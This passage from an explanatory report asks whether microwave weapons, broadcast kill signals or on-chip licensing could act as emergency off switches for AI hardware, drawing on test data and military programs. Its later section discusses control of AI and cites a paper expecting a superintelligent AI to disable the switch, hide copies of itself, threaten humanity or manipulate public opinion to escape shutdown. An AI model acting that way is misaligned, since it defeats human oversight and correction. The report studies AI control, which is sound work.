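The program a computer was running and the amount of memory it had hardly affected the threshold. Camp and Garbe ran six program routines on three of the computers, and each machine's threshold stayed nearly the same, somewhere between 1,500 and 3,000 V/m. This is consistent with the idea that a crash depends on what the computer is doing at the moment of the pulse, because the exact moment can decide whether one particular pulse causes a crash, while over many pulses the differences average out. The routines were also small and exercised two helper circuits on the mainboard, so they are a poor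 guide to a modern machine under heavy load.

When a computer failed permanently in the destruction tests, the researchers moved its parts one at a time into an identical working machine to find out which were broken. In the two computers they tested this way, the mainboard failed at about one-twentieth of the field needed to destroy the processor, the memory or the chip with the startup software. Surprisingly, the processor was among the toughest parts, even though it had by far the finest structures.

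This is a problem for an off switch, because a pulse that permanently breaks a computer may leave its processor in working order. An owner could then get the chip running again the same way it was tested in Hanover, by moving it to another board. Many AI chips are soldered to a circuit board, which would slow the repair, but the owner would still not need to buy a new chip.

### Tests in Sweden, Britain and elsewhere

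The Swedish program was broader. *Susceptibility of electronic systems to high-power microwaves* (Bäckström and Lövstrand, 2004) summarizes more than a decade of tests that the Swedish defense authorities carried out with industry and other countries. The tests exposed military equipment, cars, computers and security systems to strong fields. Bäckström and Lövstrand mainly advise other testers to study a system carefully before exposing it, because a test at high field strength covers only a small fraction of the possible frequencies, angles of arrival and other conditions.

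Electronic Environment (2015), a Swedish trade magazine, describes a test in which Bäckström and two colleagues turned an object through 120 angles, with the wave oriented in two ways at each. The 240 measurements took 48 hours. A slight change of angle could greatly change how much energy got into the object, so a test at a single angle could have made the equipment seem either tough or fragile.

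British researchers dealt with this differently. Hoad, Carter and colleagues (2004), in *Trends in EM susceptibility of IT equipment*, tested several PCs in a reverberation chamber at the defense company QinetiQ. The chamber is a metal room in which the waves bounce around while a moving reflector keeps changing their pattern, so that over time the equipment receives energy from all sides. The results were repeatable and showed differences related to the computer's specification, the manufacturer's build quality and the quality of the particular batch. The drawback is that this method averages over all directions, while a beam from outside a building comes from a single direction.

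*General electronic equipment microwave susceptibility trend as a function of frequency*, a later British paper, combined more than a decade of measurements on a wide range of equipment into a single general trend for upset. It included only equipment that the energy had entered by the back door, which makes it more relevant to servers than tests on radios or drones would be.

In a second German program, Nitsch, Camp and colleagues tested computer networks, whole computers, microprocessor boards and simple chips, and compared microwave pulses with other kinds of pulses. They also opened destroyed chips to see what had happened inside (*Susceptibility of some electronic equipment to HPEM threats*, 2004).

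*Susceptibility of generic IT-networks* reports experiments with several types and lengths of network cable. The faults included disturbed keyboards, mice and network switches, and distorted pictures on monitors. "The computer failed" can therefore refer to quite different faults, and in some of them the computer may still be running normally even though the screen is dead.

### Where upsets and damage begin

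Researchers report test results as field strengths at the equipment. Radasky and Savage point out that the field reaching the electronics is what matters, although an older definition counted only pulses of more than 100 million watts at the source as HPM.

Radasky's 2014 article gives the broadest public summary. It draws on hundreds of experiments that Metatech and laboratories in Germany, Norway, Russia, Sweden and Britain ran over fifteen years. When exposed to microwaves at a single frequency, computers and other equipment with microprocessors begin to malfunction at tens of volts per meter. Some newer PCs kept working up to about 300 V/m at certain frequencies. Ordinary products are supposed to tolerate up to 10 V/m, so that a nearby phone or walkie-talkie doesn't disturb them, and the most sensitive equipment fails at a few times that level.

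Very short pulses have to be much stronger to upset a computer. Upsets begin at around 2,000 V/m, which agrees well with Camp and Garbe's 1,500 to 3,000 V/m. Pressing the reset button did not fix some of the machines, so their operators had to reload the operating system. Lasting damage to the chips begins at around 5,000 V/m. Small handheld devices without cables are harder to damage than computers with cables and usually need more than 5,000 V/m.

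For short pulses, damage takes about two and a half times the field that upset does, or about six times the power. This gap is narrower than the general rule that upset is easier than damage might suggest. Radasky gives no general damage level for single-frequency microwaves. The gap looks much wider, between 15-fold and 170-fold in field, if their upset levels of 30 to 300 V/m are compared with the short-pulse damage level of 5,000 V/m, but this mixes two kinds of exposure and can only suggest the order of magnitude.

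These values all apply to equipment with nothing between it and the antenna. They are the levels at which problems begin in the more sensitive machines under unfavorable conditions, and many machines in the same class would keep working.

Measured damage levels are scarcer than measured upset levels because they are harder to obtain. Until a circuit fails, its response grows in proportion to the field, so engineers can measure how much energy gets in at a harmless level and scale the result up. *Methodology for destructive HPM testing*, an article on electronic.se about work at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, explains that this doesn't work for damage, because the response is no longer proportional. The only way to find the damage level is to destroy equipment, and each broken computer gives one data point.

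### Why identical machines differ

Computers of the same model differ slightly because solder joints, the fit of metal panels and the chips themselves vary within manufacturing tolerances. Hoad and colleagues saw the effect of the batch in their results. Engineers allow for this variation in ordinary interference tests. According to Electronic Design's *EMC Failures Happen*, military standards and a common international rule specify a 6 dB margin for it, a factor of two in field strength.

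There are other sources of uncertainty, such as errors in the measuring equipment and the influence of the surroundings. Some studies recommend a margin of 12 dB (a factor of about 4), others 20 dB (a factor of 10), and the article even mentions 40 dB (a factor of 100). Such margins cost money, and manufacturers tend to find them excessive, but the wide range shows that specialists have little confidence in any single number.

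The effect of a pulse also depends on factors unrelated to manufacturing, such as the position of a cable, the angle at which the pulse arrives, and its timing within the clock cycle. Nobody outside a laboratory controls or even knows these details, so test results should be reported as the probability that a pulse at a given field strength causes a crash, based on the share of pulses that did.

For short pulses, the gap between upset and damage was a factor of about two and a half. If two machines of the same model can differ by a factor of two from manufacturing alone, and by more when position and angle also vary, then a pulse that ruins one machine may only crash the one next to it and leave a third unaffected. A pulse meant to stop the equipment temporarily could therefore cause permanent damage, and one meant to cause permanent damage could leave some of the equipment able to run again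 after a restart.

This is a bigger problem for an off switch when there are many computers. If a pulse stopped each computer with a probability of 95%, the top of the uncertain zone by Camp and Garbe's measure, an average of about 50 computers in a hall of 1,000 would still be running, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in an ordinary power switch.

Laboratories have had trouble agreeing with one another. *Standards, Methods and Issues of Destructive High-Power Microwave Testing*, also on electronic.se, notes that standards now describe HPM and outline some tests, but that there is no complete standard method for complex systems. Fraunhofer INT's *Further development in test procedures for high-power electromagnetic interference* reports that the institute worked with another German institute and a Swedish one on a stable reference object that laboratories can test to compare their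 procedures. Because the object is stable, any difference in the level at which it fails must come from the laboratories.

### Are newer chips easier to disturb?

Radasky's answer in 2014 was mostly yes. He argues that older systems were less sensitive because they worked at higher voltages and lower speeds. A chip that runs on one volt can mistake a 0 for a 1 at a smaller unwanted voltage than a chip that runs on five. Newer chips also have thinner insulation, which suggests that they are easier to damage.

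Camp and Garbe tested twelve computers, and their results support him on upset. They attribute the trend to faster clocks, more components, and smaller structures on the chips, which shrank from more than 1.5 micrometers to 0.18. The trend is clear, but all three factors changed together, and the mainboards changed too, so an experiment with twelve machines can't show how much each contributed.

Yet Radasky himself reports that newer PCs withstood up to ten times the field that upset the most sensitive equipment. The results probably differ because of the computers' cases, which Camp and Garbe had removed. Faster computers give off more radio energy at high frequencies, and American and European rules limit how much may escape. Manufacturers therefore had to build tighter metal enclosures, which also block radio energy from outside. Newer computers may well be more sensitive than older ones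 without their cases but less sensitive with them.

In the Hanover tests, the processor survived twenty times the field that destroyed the mainboard. For damage, this evidence leans against the theory that thin insulation is decisive, which predicts that the processor would fail first. Two features of chips help to explain the result. Protective devices at a chip's inputs divert some of a pulse's voltage, and the wiring inside a chip collects far less voltage than a circuit board's because it is much shorter and therefore a poorer antenna.

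The protective devices can save a chip from destruction, but they do less against upset, because rectification in their diodes can produce wrong bits and contribute to a crash. The published results make it plausible that newer chips are easier to upset once the field reaches the board, but they give no good reason to believe that newer processors are easier to destroy.

The trend across these twelve PCs cannot be extended to the chips of 2026. The newest processor in Camp and Garbe's series, the Pentium III, came out in 1999, and NVIDIA's Rubin chip has about twelve thousand times as many transistors as it did. Supply voltages, insulating materials and the way chips are mounted in their packages have also changed since then.

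### The missing tests on AI hardware

AI accelerators are processors specialized for the arithmetic of AI models, and data centers run them by the thousand in servers mounted in metal racks. The Swedish, German and British papers of 2004 were written too early to cover these processors. Radasky's 2014 list includes PCs, cash machines, industrial controls, equipment from electrical substations, power supplies, network components, cars, phones, tablets and various sensors, but no servers or accelerators.

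Some more recent research on IEMI has turned to attacks that falsify the electrical signals in cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that sense or control something in the physical world. *SoK*, a 2026 survey by Jiang, Long and colleagues, covers these attacks. A false signal can make such a system act wrongly without crashing the computer. This matters a great deal for a car or a factory but rather little for switching off a server.

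None of these published programs gives a field strength at which an AI accelerator crashes or burns out. The results for PCs suggest that these thresholds would vary widely between machines, that upsets would occur at lower field strengths than damage, and that the metal around the electronics would have a strong influence. Measuring the thresholds would mean exposing complete servers to strong fields and, for the damage level, wrecking a fair number of them, each far more expensive than an old PC.

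Armed forces may have done this already. Kehs told Congress in 1998 that secrecy rules allowed him to discuss HPM only in general terms. A government that knew the failure levels of AI servers would have good reason not to publish them.

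## 2012 to 2026: military microwave weapons

The US Air Force was already destroying computers with microwaves in the late 1980s. *High Power Microwave Weapons* (McGonegal, 2020) describes a one-gigawatt (one billion watt) source called Gypsy that destroyed the circuits in a bank of personal computers. Such sources were large and stayed on the ground. In 2012 the Air Force flew a microwave source in a missile past buildings with computers inside, which is still the closest public test to an AI off switch. Since then, most of the publicly known work has gone into weapons against drones.

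### The CHAMP flight

The missile came from the Counter-electronics High-powered Microwave Advanced Missile Project (CHAMP), a three-year, $40 million program that began in 2009, according to Breaking Defense's *New Air Force Missile Turns Out Lights With Raytheon Microwave Tech* (2012). Boeing led the project and put the microwave equipment into an existing type of cruise missile, a pilotless jet-powered weapon that normally carries explosives. The equipment came from Ktech, a small company that Raytheon had bought in 2011.

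On the morning of October 16, 2012, a B-52 bomber launched the missile over western Utah. The missile flew a programmed route and fired at seven buildings, some of them multistory, within an hour. In one unoccupied building, a television camera pointed at rows of desktop computers running programs. Engineers at a nearby air base watched the computers go dark as the missile passed, and a moment later the camera failed too.

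The camera failed, so it did not record what happened next. The dark screens could mean that the computers burned out, that they crashed, or that only the monitors died. Boeing (2012) announced that the missile had knocked out the target's "data and electronic subsystems", under a headline about degrading or destroying targets. The announcement does not give the distance, the power or the number of computers that worked again afterwards.

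Other accounts made stronger claims. Lewis (2012), in *Raytheon EMP weapon tested by Boeing, USAF Research Lab*, wrote that the missile had "irreparably disabled" the computers, a stronger claim than any in Boeing's announcement. Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported that it had fried all the electronics in a simulated command bunker.

Steve Downie, who ran the Raytheon site that built the microwave payloads, was more careful in AIN's *High-Powered Microwave Weapons Note Quite Ready* (2016). He confirmed that the designers had aimed for three levels of effect, in which the target needs a reboot, needs minor repairs, or is completely destroyed. The article does not give the level of effect on the computers in Utah. Downie also said that the 2012 flights had succeeded against a hardened chemical and biological weapons facility, but he refused to discuss shielding. "Hardened" may refer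 to thick concrete or to metal screening, which would affect a microwave weapon quite differently.

The effective distance is also secret. McGonegal, an Air Force major writing from public sources, estimates that microwave weapons in general could affect targets hundreds of meters away by 2016 and might affect targets miles away by 2030. A missile avoids this limit by carrying the microwave source to the target.

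### Why CHAMP stayed a demonstrator

Four years after the flight, the Air Force had still not decided to buy the weapon. The team received new contracts worth $10 million in 2016, but Downie told AIN that these covered only two more payloads, and nobody had scheduled a flight test. He said the Air Force Research Laboratory, which ran the project, wanted improvements to the earlier designs, but he would not say which. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, where much of the work took place, thought the technology was mature and warned of "chasing perfection instead of deploying".

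In December 2016, the Air Force Research Laboratory saw "no clear path" to acquiring CHAMP, according to its fact sheet *High Power Electromagnetics* (2016). The fact sheet also mentions continuing work on the weapon's size, weight and power.

Size mattered because the missile that carried CHAMP was old, with a design dating to 1974. The laboratory's chief, Major General Thomas Masiello, wanted to shrink the payload to fit a newer missile that many more types of aircraft could carry and that was more likely to survive enemy air defenses. Before that happened, the Air Force retired the old missile in 2019, after nearly 35 years of service (Jennings, *USAF retires CALCM cruise missile*).

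Press reports in May of that year claimed that the Air Force had deployed at least 20 missiles with CHAMP payloads. That claim is hard to reconcile with McGonegal's paper from the following spring, which lists pulsed microwave weapons among technologies that never entered the operational inventory. If the 20 missiles existed, they lost their carrier within months.

In 2017 the weapon attracted attention as a possible way to stop a North Korean nuclear launch. But designers tend to protect nuclear missiles against electromagnetic pulses, because a nuclear war would produce them, according to Popular Science's *The military is testing a weapon that aims to destroy electronics*. Owners of other very important targets also have a reason to shield them.

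The Air Force Research Laboratory also overstates CHAMP's safety when it claims in its fact sheet that the weapon "completely avoids damage to infrastructure and danger to life". McGonegal notes that a cruise missile with a microwave payload cannot come back, so it needs an explosion to destroy it when its fuel runs out. People may also depend on the electronics the missile switches off.

### HiJENKS

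The successor is the High-Powered Joint Electromagnetic Non-Kinetic Strike Weapon, or HiJENKS. Air Force and Navy research organizations finished the five-year project with two months of tests at China Lake, California, in summer 2022. Jeffry Heggemeier, who headed the Air Force laboratory's electromagnetics division, said that newer technology had made the system smaller and suited to a more rugged environment, according to Military Times' *US Navy, Air Force running capstone test of new high-power microwave missile* (2022). More aircraft or missiles could therefore carry it, but the program had not chosen one.

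A Department of Defense fact sheet calls HiJENKS the department's most advanced HPM system and says that the team completed live-fire tests in August 2022. It lists disabling computer systems and disrupting industrial controls among possible uses of such weapons, with effects that may be temporary or permanent. It does not describe the targets at China Lake or what happened to them, so less is public about HiJENKS than about CHAMP, which was tested with a camera running.

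Popular Science notes that people who see a missile coming cannot tell whether it carries microwaves or explosives, and will probably respond as if to an ordinary attack. A better payload would not solve this problem. If a government sent a microwave missile toward a computer hall in another country, hoping to limit the harm, it could not count on anyone there knowing its intent before the missile arrived.

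### Weapons against drones

Drones gave microwave weapons a clearer purpose. *High-Power Microwave Systems* (Manz, 2023) reports that air defenders in the war in Ukraine were using $200,000 missiles to stop $20,000 drones. A microwave weapon uses only electricity for each shot, and its beam can cover several drones at once.

The Air Force Research Laboratory built the Tactical High-power Operational Responder, or THOR, to protect air bases. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2019) put the cost of developing the technology at about $18 million. The system packs into a 20-foot container that a C-130 transport aircraft can carry, runs from a wall plug and takes up to three hours to set up. THOR spent a year overseas, in Africa according to Manz, where Air Force security troops operated it.

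THOR was 94% reliable in its operational assessment, the program manager told reporters in 2022. This figure is easy to confuse with an earlier one for its effectiveness against targets. Newly trained operators achieved "almost 90% effectiveness" in a field assessment, according to Route Fifty's *AF’s counter-drone tech nears completion* (2021). If this means that one drone in ten kept flying, five out of a swarm of fifty would get through.

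In April 2023 the THOR team flew a swarm at the weapon in New Mexico, using types of drone that THOR had never been tested against. Rogers, in *AFRL conducts swarm technology demonstration*, the laboratory's own account, reports that the drones dropped out of the sky but gives no count, calling them only "numerous". A few months earlier, Manz wrote that THOR could disable more than 100 drones at a time.

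The Air Force paid the contractor Leidos $26 million for a prototype successor called Mjölnir, with about 50% more power. By the distance rule, a given field strength then reaches √1.5 times as far, or about 22% farther. The Air Force also paid $16.3 million for a prototype of Raytheon's Phaser, another short-range system. Sayler, DiMascio and colleagues (2024), in *Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons*, could not establish whether Phaser ever left the United States. Raytheon built CHIMERA for greater distances. In a three-week field test in 2024, it acquired targets and tracked them for their entire flight, which is necessary but not sufficient for shooting them down.

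Leonidas is made by Epirus, an American company founded in 2018. The US Army received its first prototype in late 2023, according to *Army gets first high-power microwave prototype to counter drone swarms* (Judson, 2023), and had all four prototypes by May 2024. In April 2025, soldiers used the Army's system against a swarm during a live-fire demonstration in the Philippines, as a photograph in *US Army-developed HPM tested in June 2026, official says* (Rozouvan, 2026) shows. *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles, 2026) reports that an Army prototype based on Leonidas fired at 12 drones in New Mexico in June 2026, and all 12 fell. The largest number of drones Leonidas has reportedly downed is 49 quadcopters, a figure The Trumpet's *It's On* repeats from the news site Axios.

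Aviation Week's *USMC Orders New Epirus High-Power Microwave Counter-UAS System* (2026) reports that the US Marine Corps has also ordered a vehicle-mounted Epirus system. The Army is testing its own microwave weapon, the Honey Badger.

On November 15, 2026, Aselsan announced that Ejderha, the microwave weapon it makes in Turkey, had disabled 51 drones at once, a number that matched the company's 51st anniversary. In the first part of the demonstration, Ejderha disabled two drones about 1,000 meters away, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *ASELSAN says EJDERHA disables 51 drones at once*. The article gives no distance for the 51. Aselsan's chief executive said the weapon was already in the field and in mass production.

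The two drones in the first part received their commands through a cable, so blocking a radio link would not have stopped them. This small test is more relevant to computers than the record because it suggests that the microwaves disturbed the electronics directly. However, a wired drone may still carry other antennas, such as one for satellite navigation.

| Weapon | Form | Most targets in a reported trial | Distance made public | Cost made public |
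|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAMP | Cruise missile launched from a bomber | 7 buildings | Not stated | About $40 million for the project |
| HiJENKS | Smaller payload, with no carrier chosen by mid-2022 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| THOR | 20-foot container | "Numerous" drones | Not stated | About $18 million to develop |
| Leonidas | Trailer or vehicle | 49 drones | Not stated | Not stated for the US base trial |
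| Ejderha | Ground system with radar and optical tracking | 51 drones | About 1,000 m, for two drones | Not stated |

Nearly every number here comes from a weapon's maker or the armed forces that paid for it, and the tests took place on their own ranges. A program at US bases may produce better data. The Pentagon named four weapons for it in October 2026, three lasers and the microwave weapon Leonidas. Service members will operate them for a year, and the task force in charge will record how well they perform and what they cost to run, according to Scanlon (2026), *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*.

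### Vacuum tubes and solid-state amplifiers

THOR (Manz) and Ejderha (Anadolu Ajansı, *ASELSAN'ın EJDERHA sistemi 51 dronu saniyeler içinde etkisiz hale getirdi*, 2026) produce microwaves with vacuum tubes. Leonidas uses solid-state amplifiers, which are built from transistors.

In a tube, a beam of electrons crosses a vacuum and gives up some of its energy as microwaves. Tubes can withstand very high voltages, so a single one can reach very high peak power in a very short pulse. A transistor would break down at those voltages, so a solid-state weapon combines the output of many small amplifiers. Its peak power is usually lower, but it can send longer pulses and far more of them per second. It can also steer its beam electronically, without turning the antenna, and avoid parts of the sky where friendly aircraft are flying.

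A higher peak power gives a stronger field at the same distance, so tubes should reach farther. Manz describes most of the tube systems as relatively large and best suited to fixed sites such as air bases. But a more tightly focused beam can partly make up for lower power. Andrew Lowery of Epirus told Manz that Leonidas works at greater distances than THOR.

Epirus describes the distance only as "tactically relevant", which Manz guesses means something like 10 km. That seems optimistic, because producing the same field at 10 km as at 1 km takes a hundred times the effective radiated power, and Aselsan advertised a distance of 1 km for a tube system three years later.

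### Chinese work on very powerful sources

China has worked on directed-energy weapons (lasers and microwave weapons) since at least the 1980s and has made steady progress on microwaves, according to a US government commission cited by the Congressional Research Service. But the Chinese weapons the service then describes are all lasers.

News coverage of Chinese research often confuses simulations, drivers and complete weapons. A computer simulation predicts what a design should do before anyone has built it. A driver is the electrical machine that feeds a microwave source. Its power is always higher than the power that leaves the antenna, because the source turns only part of the electricity into microwaves. A complete weapon needs a driver, a source and an antenna, and it has to aim, keep cool and survive being driven around.

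In early 2026, the press covered a driver from an institute in Xi'an with a reported output of 20 gigawatts. This is a serious machine, but its output alone is little evidence of a usable weapon. McGonegal mentions an American device that produced 20 gigawatts in 2003, yet in 2020 he reported no fielded American weapon of this type.

China has vehicle-mounted microwave weapons and displayed some, intended for use against drones, at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. The parade did not show how well they work, and drones are a much easier target than a building full of computers. Russia may be developing microwave weapons too, but the Congressional Research Service has only unconfirmed reports of this. Manz counts more than a dozen countries working on the technology, most of them US allies.

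### From a drone to a server

The makers encourage the idea that a weapon that stops drones will stop other machines. Epirus advertises Leonidas as effective against electronic threats "beyond just drones", and Lowery told Manz that the effect can reach "a computer, a camera, engine control, or any other circuit", which is correct as a statement about circuits.

The trials show only how microwaves affect drones, which are more exposed than servers. A drone is small and flies in the open, usually with nothing between it and the weapon's antenna. It is built to be light, so it has little metal to shield it, and its own antennas let energy in. A server sits in a metal case, in a rack, inside a building, and exchanges data over cables.

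Much of the damage to a drone also comes from its fall. If a quadcopter's motors stop at a height of 20 meters, it hits the ground in about two seconds. Manz writes that a weapon against drones can therefore use less power, because it only needs to confuse the electronics. A server that crashes for two seconds, however, stays in its rack and can restart.

The operators of a microwave weapon used against drones can see whether it has worked, and they can fire again at any drone that keeps flying. Operators targeting a data center from outside would have to keep firing without knowing whether they still needed to.

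The CHAMP missile is a better comparison because it was tested on computers inside buildings. The test makes an off switch more plausible than all the drone trials combined do, because it showed that microwaves from outside can at least interrupt desktop computers in some kinds of building. But the targets were office desktops rather than servers in metal racks, and the number that recovered is not public. CHAMP could emit up to 100 pulses over some minutes of flight. If the pulses only made servers crash, the missile might keep them from restarting during those minutes, but they could restart once it had gone.

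The US Navy can find out more at its test site in Dahlgren, Virginia. Manz describes how engineers there converted two multistory buildings to represent different types of construction and shielding. They could fill the buildings with computer networks, servers, telephone systems and industrial controls and expose them to radio energy. The site dates from before the AI boom but has stayed in use. The armed forces also keep a database on the vulnerability of equipment, and Sayler and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Pentagon was building another on what microwave weapons do to their targets.

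The Pentagon may well know how servers inside a building behave under a microwave beam. *Army Directed Energy Weapons, and More from CRS* (Federation of American Scientists, 2018) quotes a Congressional Research Service complaint that most of the Pentagon's HPM programs were secret, which made outside examination "problematic". The secret programs could have produced a much better capability than the public record suggests, but they could equally have produced disappointing results, which would fit the slow history of CHAMP at least as well.

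### What a government would have to own

Using microwaves as an emergency off switch for AI would require a weapon built in advance, a trained crew and a way to get the weapon close enough to its target. Only national weapons programs have produced such weapons for use against buildings. CHAMP needed a bomber, a cruise missile, a very large test range and about three years to reach its first full test. HiJENKS took another five years, and in 2022 it still had no vehicle to carry it.

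The systems for drone defense are cheaper and easier to move, and some armed forces already have them. But their crews train to protect bases from airborne threats, and a government could not assume that the same equipment would work on a building. McGonegal adds that microwave weapons need substantial support from intelligence staff who know the target well. A government could ask the owner of a domestic data center for this information, but it could presumably also ask the owner to turn off the power.

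Civil authorities also have to be involved. In February 2026, US border officers fired a laser weapon near Fort Bliss, Texas, at an object that may have been a party balloon. Nobody had coordinated this with the Federal Aviation Administration, which closed the airspace around El Paso's airport, as Scoles reports. The military is therefore working with the agency in advance of the trial at US bases. A microwave weapon near a city would need at least as much preparation.

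Money alone has not solved these problems. The Pentagon received $1.1 billion for unclassified laser and microwave programs in the 2024 budget year and asked for $789.7 million for 2025. Even so, as of January 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no directed-energy "program of record", meaning a program with an established place in the Pentagon's long-term plans and budget. In September the Army awarded a $464.8 million contract for laser weapons, which the maker calls the first production contract for directed-energy weapons in US history (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*).

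## 2021 to early 2026: proposals to stop AI through its hardware

Engineers built CHAMP and Leonidas for use against enemy electronics and drones. People who worried about a rogue AI rarely mentioned microwaves, but they did discuss hardware. Even a very capable program cannot run without a working chip. A software safeguard runs on the same machine as the AI it should restrain, and an AI that can rewrite software might delete the safeguard or copy itself to a computer that has none.

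Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, make this argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. They think that an ASI able to modify its own code would defeat any safeguard inside that code. Yampolskiy had argued earlier that nobody could control such a system, and another group had argued that nobody could contain it. According to the 2021 paper, both arguments depend on the safeguards being part of the AI's software, so they don't rule out protection in the machines around it. That is fair, but someone still has to show that a particular piece of hardware would work.

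The choice of hardware to target also matters. An AI needs power, processors, memory and communication, but Wittkotter and Yampolskiy point out that only the memory, which holds its code and data, makes it that particular AI. If someone cuts the power, the system can restart from its files when the power returns. Similarly, burning out a building full of expensive processors may cripple a large model for a long time, but if its files survive on a drive somewhere, whoever has them can run it again on other chips.

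### A broadcast that resets every device

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy proposed a "Kill ASI Switch", a hardware component in every computing device that waits for an emergency signal, sent by worldwide radio broadcast or over the internet. The component could also act by itself if a regular "All-OK" message stopped coming, in case nobody was left to send the signal or someone had tampered with the switch.

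A device that received the signal would go into a safe mode, erase the AI's code and data, and keep the AI from coming back. Ideally, the device's owner would notice nothing. Small separate processors called watchdogs would make this possible. They would sit between a computer's main processor and its storage or network connection and let through only programs on an approved list. Software on the main processor could not alter the watchdogs. The switch could also target a single misbehaving AI, while cooperative AIs kept backups in official "shelters".

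The switch would have to be compulsory in every country, and it would not work on devices already in use. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy accept that people would have to retrofit or destroy those devices, including memory sticks and CDs, because an AI might hide a copy of itself on them. They also expect an ASI to fight back by disabling the switch, threatening humanity, or moving somewhere the signal cannot reach. They think its easiest option would be to manipulate public opinion until people gave up the switch voluntarily.

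The proposal is closer to a list of requirements than a design. It describes the switch itself in only a few paragraphs and refers to an unpublished paper for the rest, so the engineering is hard to judge. The political requirement looks close to impossible to meet, because the AI would still have somewhere to go if even one country refused.

### A signal to obey and a field that overwhelms

A reset broadcast is easy to confuse with a microwave weapon because both send out radio waves. The broadcast carries a message that an antenna picks up and a receiver amplifies, and the device then does what its makers built it to do. As with a mobile phone, a tiny voltage at the antenna is enough. A microwave weapon, which carries no message, has to force a far larger voltage into circuits that have no antenna.

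Even if the two voltages differ by a factor of only 100,000, the powers differ by the square of that, or ten billion. This is why ordinary transmitters can send a message across a country, while a microwave weapon has to be close to its target.

A microwave weapon needs a lot of power, but the target hardware needs no preparation. A broadcast shutdown signal works only on devices that contain the switch, whereas a strong enough microwave field can disturb any chip, including an old one, a stolen one, or one whose maker deliberately left the switch out.

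Metal shielding protects against both the weapon and the message, but it is much more effective against the message. A shielded room would cut off a faint broadcast, while a weapon's operators could still overcome the shielding by finding more power or moving closer.

### Off switches inside the chip

Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, behind metal and in an unknown place. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) therefore proposes that the chip stop by itself unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

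Petrie's design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each controls something simple that the chip cannot do without, such as part of its addition or the routing of data, and each keeps its own count of how much work it may still allow:

1. When the chip powers on, the count is zero and the block permits nothing.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorizes the chip, probably through the chip's owner.
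3. The authorizer uses a secret key to produce a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the license against a public key wired permanently into the chip, and raises its count.
5. Each operation lowers the count by one, and at zero the block stops working until a new license arrives.

The random number keeps an owner from reusing an old license. It is 128 bits long, so it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use fewer than four trillion of them, so a repeat is practically impossible.

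Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100, an earlier AI chip. The large number of blocks makes the switch hard to remove. In most computer security an attacker needs to find only one hole, but here an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without breaking the circuits next to them. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with about a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A government with its own chip experts would be harder to stop.

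The keys are the obvious weak point. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licenses, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to act together to issue a license. He does not specify the parties, though he mentions national regulators and the members of a treaty.

Licensing can also be too slow in an emergency. Petrie would make licenses last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work, but an AI that went rogue just after a renewal could then run for days too. The count goes back to zero when the chip loses power, however, so cutting the electricity and withholding the next license would stop the chip immediately and keep it off. A microwave pulse that forced a full power reset would have the same result. With such chips, even an upset could have a lasting effect,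 which removes one of the main objections to microwaves. A power cut would have the same lasting effect without requiring a weapon.

Chips of this kind were some way off when Petrie wrote in September 2025. Two months earlier, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) had graded the technical readiness of different ways to restrict AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They gave data-center controls the top grade, meaning that no technical obstacle remains. Controls built into the chip got the lowest grade, reserved for technologies that have no working prototype or whose important details are unsettled.

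Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, supervises it, and has an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They also describe checking roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to remote servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Most of the methods in their report needed years of research, but they argue that inspectors who can enter a data center and count the chips can often replace the missing technology.

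*AI Takeover Failsafes*, an undated web page, compares 16 ways of stopping a superintelligent AI. It rates kill switches in chips as the most durable option that leaves civilization standing. The reasoning is that an AI would need its own chip factories to escape the switches, and that robots are decades away from running such factories without people. The point about factories makes sense, but "decades" is a guess. The rating also means little if some countries refuse to require the switches, which the table lists as a possibility.

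### "Burn all GPUs"

People who debate AI alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, use the much blunter expression "burn all GPUs" for stopping AI through hardware. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that run most AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, used the expression in a widely read 2022 essay as an example of a "pivotal act", a single action drastic enough to keep everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

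In Yudkowsky's example, a friendly AI builds microscopic machines that find and melt the chips, without using any electromagnetic weapon. He used the example to show roughly how powerful an AI would have to be before it could protect the world from other AIs, rather than to propose a plan, and he said that he would not actually want to do this.

Others took the phrase more literally and asked whether a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could disable AI hardware. One answer was that small electronics without long cables would probably survive, while the power grid might not, leaving the chips intact but without electricity. That answer fits the evidence from the 1962 tests.

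If a group destroyed the world's AI chips without broad support, governments would also probably unite against that group rather than against AI. Factories could make new chips, so the attack would only delay AI, and nobody could repeat it. The factories look like a better target for policy, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips.

### Threats against a rival's AI project

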